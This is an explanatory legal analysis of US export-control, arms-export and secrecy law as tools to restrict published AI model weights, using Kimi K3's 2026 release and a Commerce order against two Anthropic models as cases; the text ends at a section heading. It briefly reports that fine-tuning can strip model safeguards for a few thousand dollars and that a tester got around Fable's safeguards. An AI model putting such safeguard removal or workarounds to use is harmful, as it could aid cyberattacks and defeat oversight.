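# Legal tools that could restrict the possession or use of published AI model weights

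## What happens to model weights after publication, and what a law could act on

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial-intelligence model learns in training. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others post them online. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, even if its licence restricts use. Several kinds of law might restrict who may publish, keep or use such files: export controls, arms-export and secrecy law, sanctions, rules on foreign technology, purchasing rules, and criminal offences. Legislators wrote most of these to deal with other things, such as machine tools, munitions and hostile companies, and it is far from clear how much any of them can do about a file that people have already copied.

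The question became practical in the United States in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones, on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. K3 is a convenient test case because its size, licence and first days in circulation are well documented.

### What the files contain

A program runs a language model by turning text into numbers, multiplying them by tables of weights in one layer after another, and calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Nearly all of those layers have 896 blocks of weights, called experts, but each token passes through only 16 of them, so about 104 billion weights are used to produce each token.

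Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. A copy on Hugging Face, a US platform widely used for sharing models, consists of 118 files, 96 of which hold the weights. The others are small, and include a licence, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and about 62 kilobytes of Python code.

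Once users have the weights, they need nothing more from the developer. Free programs from other groups can run the model, and they don't need to contact a server in China to start. Interconnected, a technology blog, wrote on release day that anyone with the computing resources can run K3 without dealing with its maker. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts weight files with Huawei's telecoms equipment because people can copy the files, run them on their own machines and keep them forever. Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded file, even though it can close a customer's account.

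Storing the files is cheap, but running the model is expensive because different tokens use different experts, so the whole model has to sit in fast memory. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, one of the free programs for running models, gives a lower minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 processors, with several machines for real traffic. The hardware can also be rented. On 28 July, Hyperstack, a cloud company with an obvious interest in the result, got the full model running on 32 older H100 processors at a total of $64 an hour. A private person with some technical skill could not run K3 at home, but could rent enough hardware to run it for an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

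### One release, step by step

For eleven days after the announcement, outsiders could use K3 only as an online service and could not download its weights. According to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), Moonshot had scheduled the upload for midnight UTC on 27 July, which was the evening of 26 July in Washington.

People began mirroring the weights at once. The 118-file copy on Hugging Face is in another user's storage, is dated 27 July, and has duplicates on delivery servers in the United States and the European Union. That copy would remain if Moonshot deleted its own page. Downloading the full set takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection, and the files fit on a two-terabyte drive. People can then copy them from disk to disk without any host.

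People then compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, which lowers its quality somewhat. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide offers a 594-gigabyte version that reaches about 78.9 per cent on Unsloth's "top-1" accuracy measure. One individual posted a 330-gigabyte version, about a fifth of the original size. By the uploader's figures in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, it matches the full model on a programming test and scores 79.5 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with the full model's 85 per cent. Because compression changes the files, a digital fingerprint of Moonshot's originals would match neither version.

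Further training changes what the model does. LMSYS (2026), the group behind another of the free programs, trained the released files for 12 hours with a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent. The starting score is suspiciously low for K3, so the run probably shows only that outsiders can train the files, which is what matters for a law. Training can also remove safeguards. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China put the cost of removing them from a model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

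Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Hugging Face's *I have done nothing but stack layers for 3 days ~ me* describes how a hobbyist stacked Moonshot's K2 models into a 3.5-trillion-parameter experiment and named the files "kimi-k3" before the real K3 existed. A rule that listed forbidden models by name would cover that file but not a renamed copy of the real K3. Compression, further training and merging all produce what lawyers and engineers would call a derivative model. So does distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, although the new model need not contain any of the old weights.

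Other companies sell K3 as a service. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter on release day, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue and its affiliates' together exceed $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Large hosts therefore need a contract with a Chinese company, and a law could forbid such contracts. A person who only downloads the files does not need one.

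The last step, in which a business puts the model inside a product under its own brand, is the hardest to see. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model. The House committees describe a general pattern in which somebody downloads a model once, adapts and renames it, and passes it into other products that do not disclose where it came from.

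### Acts and parties

A law could forbid, license or tax each of these steps, and some leave much more evidence than others.

| Act | Who does it with Kimi K3 | What an authority could find |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Moonshot AI, once per release | A public announcement and a dated upload |
| Hosting files for download | Hugging Face and users with mirrors there | A public page, an account, server logs |
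| Downloading | Anyone | A log entry at the host; nothing if the copy came from a friend's disk |
| Possessing | Anyone who kept a copy | Nothing, short of a search |
| Running | Owners or renters of large machines | Rental records, if the user rents |
| Modifying | Engineers, hobbyists | Nothing until someone shares or sells the result |
| Selling a service | The providers on OpenRouter | Prices, customers, a contract with Moonshot |
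| Buying for government | A federal agency or its contractor | Tenders, contracts, audits |

K3's weights are already published, so a ban on publishing could affect only future releases. A law on possession or private modification would cover the existing copies, but an authority can observe almost none of this activity.

Four kinds of parties have different relationships to K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. The developer, Moonshot AI, is outside American territory and has already published the weights, but it wants American customers, chips and hosting partners. A US company that hosts the weights for download has servers, staff and a legal address that a regulator can easily reach. A company may also host K3 by running it for customers, and a rule that covers one kind of hosting may not cover the other. A US business that builds on K3 may have fine-tuned it, renamed it and sold the result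 without ever contacting or paying Moonshot. A private person has a copy on a disk, perhaps unused, and has no contract or customers.

### Four kinds of legal power

Some laws give the government power over an item. Export controls are the usual example. The rule describes the item, and the restriction still applies when the item changes hands. A rule for weights would need a workable description that settles whether the 330-gigabyte version of Kimi K3 still counts as K3, and whether a merge of K3 with another model does.

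Other legal tools give the government power over a named party. If it put Moonshot on a list, for example, dealings with Moonshot would be restricted, but the list would not cover the model file itself. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a listed company but does not prevent an American from downloading a public model.

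A legal power over transactions covers dealings between parties, such as sales, service contracts and licence agreements. The agreement that K3's licence requires from large hosts is clearly a transaction with a foreign company. It is much less clear whether a free download from a stranger's mirror is a transaction and, if so, with whom.

Finally, the government can decide what it buys. It can refuse a weight file without settling how the law should classify one, and it can write that refusal into its contracts. An Atlantic Council commentary that argues against a ban still accepts that Washington has wide discretion over its purchases. Sharma observed in September 2026 that every restriction Congress had enacted on Chinese models worked through government purchasing.

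### Statute, rule and executive order

An American restriction can take three legal forms. One is a statute, which Congress enacts by passing a bill that the President signs or by overriding a veto. A statute can create a new crime or a new power, and only the Constitution limits it.

An agency such as the Commerce Department can make rules only under authority that a statute gives it. Normally it publishes a draft, takes comments and responds to them, although Congress has waived those steps for many military and foreign-affairs matters. A court can strike down a rule that goes further than the statute allows. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what the statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

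An executive order is an instruction from the President that binds officials in the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. The Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because neither gave him the power to seize them.

So an order that made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models would need authority from a statute and would be subject to that statute's limits. The obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President who has declared an emergency block dealings with foreign interests. But the Act exempts informational materials, and Stout notes that courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

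### The summer of 2026

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to act against Chinese AI before K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026) described four ideas from the previous year: putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a security advisory to discourage use, an executive order on liability for hosts, and Commerce Department rules on supply chains. Officials who worried about harming innovation had blocked all four. Axios' unnamed sources said K3 had revived the ideas. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented.

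On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable on an industrial scale to build K3 and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said within hours that sanctions and an Entity List designation were possible. Moonshot denied the distillation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the charge technically weak and cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable had come out too late to have mattered much. The article lists other measures officials floated, including an emergency declaration under IEEPA, a ban in government systems, warning letters and disclosure duties.

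Industry answered with two letters, which later accounts sometimes confuse. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed one on 22 July, arguing against denying American start-ups models that are available abroad. The better-known letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. It had 25 corporate signatories when Lichtenberg (2026) reported on it in *Fortune* that afternoon. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026) gave a count of 235 in *Open letters about AI development* on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 on 3 August. Just Security's figure of 179 seems to refer to the Y Combinator letter.

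The signatories of the Microsoft letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter does not mention China, which left room for a policy of supporting open weights while opposing Chinese ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described the administration as leaning that way on the day the letter appeared. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

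In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. It did not publish the text. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, and the treatment of Chinese models remained under separate negotiation. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which the House committees used in their November report on American companies' use of Chinese models.

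## Export controls and the exclusion for published software

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. Exports include emailing a controlled file to Toronto or showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, as well as physical shipments.

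A company determines whether it needs a licence in four steps. First, it checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. Second, it looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Third, it checks whether its planned action counts as an export or a related act that the rules treat the same way. Finally, it checks whether the item requires a licence for the intended recipient and use. Weights that anyone can download are not subject to the EAR, so the last three steps don't apply to them.

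### Why a downloadable file falls outside the rules

The EAR can apply to Kimi K3 even though Moonshot made it in China. The rules cover everything located in the United States, including a copy of K3 on an American server, as well as American items abroad and some foreign items that depend on American technology.

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore not subject to the EAR, once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the section as of August 2026, gives as examples public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that any individual can buy, and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". Moonshot posted its model weights on such a site on 27 July.

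It doesn't matter much whether weights are software or technology, because the exclusion covers both. BIS has described AI models as software programs while listing their weights under technology. Arguing that weights are neither, because they are a table of numbers, might avoid the exclusion, but BIS would then struggle to show that it had jurisdiction over them, since the EAR apply only to commodities, software and technology.

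Posting a modified version of K3 publishes that version too, so the 330-gigabyte compressed version, like the original, is not subject to the EAR. If a business fine-tunes K3 and keeps the result private, the new weights are unpublished and the exclusion does not cover them. Some fine-tuning methods add a small set of weights and leave the originals unchanged. In that case, only the added weights would be subject to the EAR, and the original 1.56 terabytes would remain excluded.

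In practice this places little burden on the business. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own on the control list are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a licence. The exceptions are embargoed countries, certain weapons and military uses, and blacklisted recipients such as those on the Entity List.

### Restrictive licences and gated downloads

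K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This probably does not make K3 unpublished, because section 734.7 concerns restrictions on distributing the item, while Moonshot's condition concerns making money from it. Someone who runs a free mirror can still give copies to anyone.

BIS once drew a similar line for encryption. An older version of its rules, reproduced by CaseMine, allowed the export of publicly available encryption source code under a licence exception, even if users owed a royalty on products they developed from it. The provision is helpful only as an analogy, because BIS has since removed it and it governed a licence exception, not the definition of "published".

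The exclusion is harder to apply if a licence forbids users to share the weights. Even if anyone could download the file, on a plain reading it would not be published, because its dissemination would be restricted. A developer could therefore bring its own release back under the EAR with one badly chosen clause. A "research only" clause should not have that effect, because it restricts how people use the file rather than whom they give it to.

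Some developers also require users to fill out a form before downloading a model. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, which offers guidance for researchers, describes publicly available material as including what is on a website "with no access controls". Read strictly, that would leave out a model that requires a form. But the regulation also allows subscriptions that are open to any individual who wants one, and a form that admits everyone is much closer to that than to selective access. A developer that vets applicants and rejects some has a weaker claim to the exclusion.

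### The one attempt to list model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on the control list once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091. BIS reasoned that a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the trained weights are the valuable part. It wanted the most advanced American weights stored on foreign servers only under strict security. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them to anyone in any country, and officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security before granting one.

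According to an alert on JD Supra, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* reports that BIS also extended the control to some weights produced abroad. It also describes a warning to American cloud companies to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

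A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token, or about 6.2 × 10^11 operations per token for K3's 104 billion active weights. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take roughly 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier K2 model on 15.5 trillion. A model as capable as K3 could therefore plausibly fall below the threshold BIS set to cover the most advanced systems in the world, even if Moonshot had kept the weights secret.

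Derivative models make it harder to decide which training operations to count. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a company privately trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. If all the training counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company's version exceeds the threshold. If only the company's own training counts, its version is at less than a third of the threshold. A regulator can choose either method, but both have drawbacks. Counting all the training puts a lightly modified version of a published model under control when the base model is large. Counting only the company's training lets it build on someone else's huge training run without including those operations in the total. Compression and merging add little under either method because they need little or no training, and distillation can produce a strong model from a much smaller run.

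None of this would have applied to published weights. BIS limited the entry to closed models, and the security conditions central to the rule would have made no sense for a file that anyone can download anonymously.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before that date, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce it. Many accounts date the rescission to this announcement, but 4E091, the entry for model weights, stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. For much of that time, policymakers in Washington argued about whether the government had any power over AI models. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

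### Could BIS narrow the exclusion?

BIS could probably change the exclusion for published software, at least under the export statute, because the exclusion rests on a regulation, section 734.7. BIS adopted the current version in its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and has amended it three times since. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR, also lacks the exemption for informational materials that limits the President's emergency powers under IEEPA, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS can also act quickly. When Commerce issued new chip rules in November 2026, it relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

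The section itself sets precedents by keeping two kinds of published material under control. One is encryption software listed under ECCN 5D002, although published object code (the machine-readable form of a program) is exempt if the matching source code meets certain criteria. The criteria mostly require making the source code public and, for non-standard cryptography, telling the government where it is.

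Under the other exception, software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in an electronic format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The exception does not cover a written description of the same part.

The gun-file exception would appeal to a regulator who wanted to control weights, because it covers a file for what a machine can do with it. A weight file is also useless to a human reader and ready to load into a machine. But a receiver file produces one object, which the control list already names, while K3 produces computer code, translations, homework and possibly help with a cyberattack. BIS would have to say which of these made the file dangerous. Both exceptions also depend on existing entries in the control list. For weights, BIS would have to write a new ECCN as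 well as a new exception, and the ECCN would have to cover published models, which 4E091 never did. Encryption code and gun files have both led to First Amendment lawsuits, and weights surely would too.

Suppose BIS did all this and the courts let it stand. What would change for K3?

Moonshot could go on distributing the files from China, since sending a Chinese file from China to Ohio is not an export from the United States. A platform that stores the weights for download would have to get licences, block foreign visitors or take the files down, because BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the country as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An American business could still build on K3 at home, but would need permission to ship a product containing the weights to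 a customer in France, and perhaps to let a French engineer in its own office handle them. A private person could keep a copy on a disk and run it, but mailing the disk abroad would be an offence.

So the main effect would be to stop Americans from exporting a Chinese model that foreigners could still get from China. Export controls restrict what leaves the country, but the officials who worried about K3 in the summer of 2026 mostly wanted to keep it from coming in, or to slow down the company that made it.

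### The order against Anthropic

Commerce used the EAR in June 2026 to restrict two AI models, but both were American and nobody could download them. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would need an individual licence "until further notice" to export them, re-export them or release them to foreign nationals, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. This included foreign nationals in the United States, among them Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

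Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the episode the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They are quick to issue and confidential, so outsiders may not learn the terms until somebody leaks them. Bloomberg published this one four days later.

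Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow workaround, which exposed a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models shared.

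The legal citations were odd. *Harvard Law Review* identifies two. One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users connected with a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order applied to every foreign national, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use Fable served. The other was a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House of Representatives called the action a significant new application of export control authority to AI.

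### Is using a model an export?

One question under export controls is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Canada gets an answer from Fable. The user receives text, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Under the EAR, sending an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The June order could therefore apply to foreign persons in the United States only if letting them use Fable counted as releasing the technology in it.

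*Harvard Law Review* gives several reasons to doubt that using a model counts as a release of its technology. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology if the technology is never revealed. A Fable user does not see the weights, architecture or source code. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distilling a model from its answers should.

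BIS's guidance supports this reading. In 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley, BIS has consistently taken the view in later opinions that a company does not export software by running it on an American server for foreign users, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Traditionally, then, offering people abroad the use of unpublished software was not an export, although offering it for download is. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law that way too. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already covered it.

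Commerce could have answered that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. Anthropic had warned that Chinese laboratories were extracting its models' abilities in this way. Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the model's outputs are the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify when a model writes them for a foreign user. In that case nobody could dispute that a release had occurred. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any category of output, and most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with controlled items.

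The exclusion for published software came up here too, and *Harvard Law Review* calls it a plausible defence for Anthropic. It seems weak as a defence of the models themselves. The regulation does mention open subscriptions, and anyone could subscribe to Fable, but subscribers bought the model's answers. Anthropic had never made the weights available to anybody.

### The lawsuit and the retreat

The challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that sells drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to throw out the order and claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion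 argued that the government had gone beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

The government began to ease the controls three days later. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick found the safeguards adequate for a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The permission extended to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the original order, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards. Cody took the reversal as a sign of how hard it is to restrict one company's model while others offer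 comparable ones (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

Legion dropped its case after access was restored. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reported the dismissal at the end of July. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could send the same kind of letter again, and the recipient would have to challenge it from the beginning.

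### Why the same order could not recall Kimi K3

The June order worked in practice, whatever its legal merits. It was addressed to one company, Anthropic, which had offices in San Francisco and a great deal to lose. Every use of Fable passed through servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could end all use of it in an evening.

K3 cannot be switched off in that way. A letter to Moonshot could at most have closed the company's online service to Americans. A letter from Lutnick to Hugging Face would have faced a legal obstacle, because BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter only on items subject to the EAR, and section 734.7 excludes published software. Even a host that complied could delete only the copies on its own machines. A person with the weights on a disk would not have received a letter, and merely keeping a file is not an export.

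The table follows the four steps for K3, for a private derivative of it, and for Fable 5 as it stood in June 2026.

| Step | Kimi K3, as posted | A US company's private fine-tune of K3 | Fable 5, as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the EAR? | No, because Moonshot published it | Yes, as to the unpublished weights | Yes, as to the weights |
| On the control list? | Irrelevant | No; it falls into EAR99 | 4E091 was still in the regulations, but BIS had promised not to enforce it |
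| Is there an export? | Irrelevant | Yes, if the company sends the file abroad | Disputed; the weights never left Anthropic's servers |
| Licence needed? | No | Only for certain destinations, recipients and uses | Yes, because Lutnick's letter imposed one |

The private fine-tune shows that the EAR can give BIS some control over a derivative of a published model. If BIS had a specific reason to worry about that company's version, it could in principle send the company an "is informed" letter, but it would first have to know that the version existed.

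### Controls at a chokepoint

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. On this view, regulators should target resources needed to run the model that are scarce, hard to copy and held by identifiable companies, rather than the published file. The weights are a chokepoint only until the developer publishes them, but chips and the data centres that rent them out remain chokepoints afterwards.

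Seven weeks after Khawam's article, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that fits this argument well. BIS had controlled shipments of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country because BIS did not consider remote computing an export. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, addresses this gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

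BIS attached the licence requirement to the chip itself, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same rule applies to anyone who later re-exports the chips or changes their use. This avoids most of the argument over Fable, since nobody doubts that a processor is an item or that shipping one is an export. Wiley thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not quite overturn it.

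"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to act as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. According to the White House, Moonshot had used export-controlled servers in Thailand.

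The rule could matter a good deal to Moonshot. If the company cannot rent thousands of good processors abroad, it will find it harder to train a successor to K3 or will have to rely on Chinese chips. How much harder is difficult to predict, because the rule depends on what sellers know about their customers' customers, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details.

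The rule does very little to restrict K3. Hyperstack ran the full model on 32 H100s, about 4 per cent of the threshold, so even a Chinese company could rent enough foreign hardware to run K3 without triggering the new control. The rule does not target American customers, so a US host can still serve K3, a US business can still build with it, and a private person can still rent the machines to run a copy.

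## Arms-export and secrecy law

Kimi K3 is outside the Commerce Department's rules because Moonshot published it. American weapons law protects published material less. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President can control the import and export of "defense articles" and "defense services" by putting them on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) applies the Act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). According to *Bartlett's Annotated ITAR*, the regulations forbid anyone to export or temporarily import listed items without approval. Nuclear secrecy law goes further and covers facts that a private person works out alone.

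Neither arms-export law nor secrecy law covers K3 today. This section examines what the government would have to change in each, and whether the change would matter once copies of the weights exist.

### How something becomes a munition

Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?* defines a defense article as any item or technical data on the Munitions List. The list has 21 categories, from firearms to submarines. When it is unclear whether the list covers a product, DDTC can decide through a "commodity jurisdiction" procedure. A 1990s text of the rules, archived by the privacy group EPIC, reserves the procedure for cases of doubt within the government. If DDTC decides that a product falls under another agency's jurisdiction, usually Commerce's, the ITAR stop applying to it unless the list changes or DDTC later decides differently.

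The State Department can also add items to the U.S. Munitions List. Under the current policy, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, a new item qualifies if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. The department places it in Category XXI, a temporary category, until it writes a specific entry. Congress has barred courts from reviewing whether a designation is correct, although an exporter can still argue that the designation is unconstitutional.

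Technical data is mainly information, such as blueprints and instructions, needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defense article. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* also lists classified information about defense articles, inventions under a government secrecy order, and software "directly related to defense articles". The definition excludes information in the public domain and general science taught at universities.

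*Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (eCFR) requires an American to get a licence before disclosing technical data to a foreign person by any means, including a conversation or a phone call. The requirement applies even inside the United States, as Commerce's deemed-export rule does. But the ITAR treat the disclosure as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, while Commerce counts only the person's most recent citizenship.

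### Publication without approval

Commerce's exclusion for published software and the ITAR's exclusion for the public domain look alike, and Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* prints both. Commerce's exclusion covers unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on a public website, and does not require anyone's permission.

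The ITAR version lists eight routes into the public domain and does not mention the internet. Seven are newsstands and bookstores, open subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at American universities. The eighth is public release in any form, but only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

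On a lenient reading, only the eighth route requires approval, and a public website is similar enough to a library to qualify without approval. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells researchers that websites with no access controls qualify. On a strict reading, every route requires prior approval, because putting controlled data in a bookshop without it would itself be an unlicensed export. No American agency approved Moonshot's upload, so on the strict reading the upload would not have put K3 in the public domain.

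In June 2015 the department tried to write the strict reading into the rules. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed to recognise internet posting as a way to put material in the public domain, but a second paragraph denied public-domain status to anything released without authorisation. Export Law Blog thought the second paragraph cancelled out the first. Jones Day's *Top Three Revisions to Key ITAR Definitions Proposed by Department of State* (2015) warned that releasing material without prior approval would count as an export violation. The proposal would also have penalised people who passed on data that they knew someone else had posted without authorisation, which for a listed model would have included anyone running a mirror.

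State Department officials described the approval requirement as "not new". Export Law Blog replied that the department had taken a very different position in the 1990s, in the *Bernstein* litigation over encryption code. The department has not adopted the proposed paragraph, and its place in the regulations is still marked "reserved".

But officials had already acted on the strict reading. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit, posted plans for the first working, fully 3D-printable handgun. Within days the State Department ordered it to remove the files, on the theory that posting technical data where foreigners could download it was an unlicensed export. The group complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

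Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the following year a federal appeals court refused to let it repost the files while the case continued. Von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* explains that the judges reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were online, so mistakenly allowing them to be posted would do permanent harm, while mistakenly keeping them offline would do only temporary harm. The government settled in 2018. A State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

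The judges' argument about irreversible harm supports an order against a file that is not yet public, but it does little to support one against K3, which became public on 27 July 2026. The gun files also show that the legal treatment of a file can depend heavily on which department is in charge. When the government moved control of most of them to Commerce in 2020, BIS had to write its special exception for files ready for a 3D printer, because otherwise anyone could have removed them from control by posting them.

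### Listing a model

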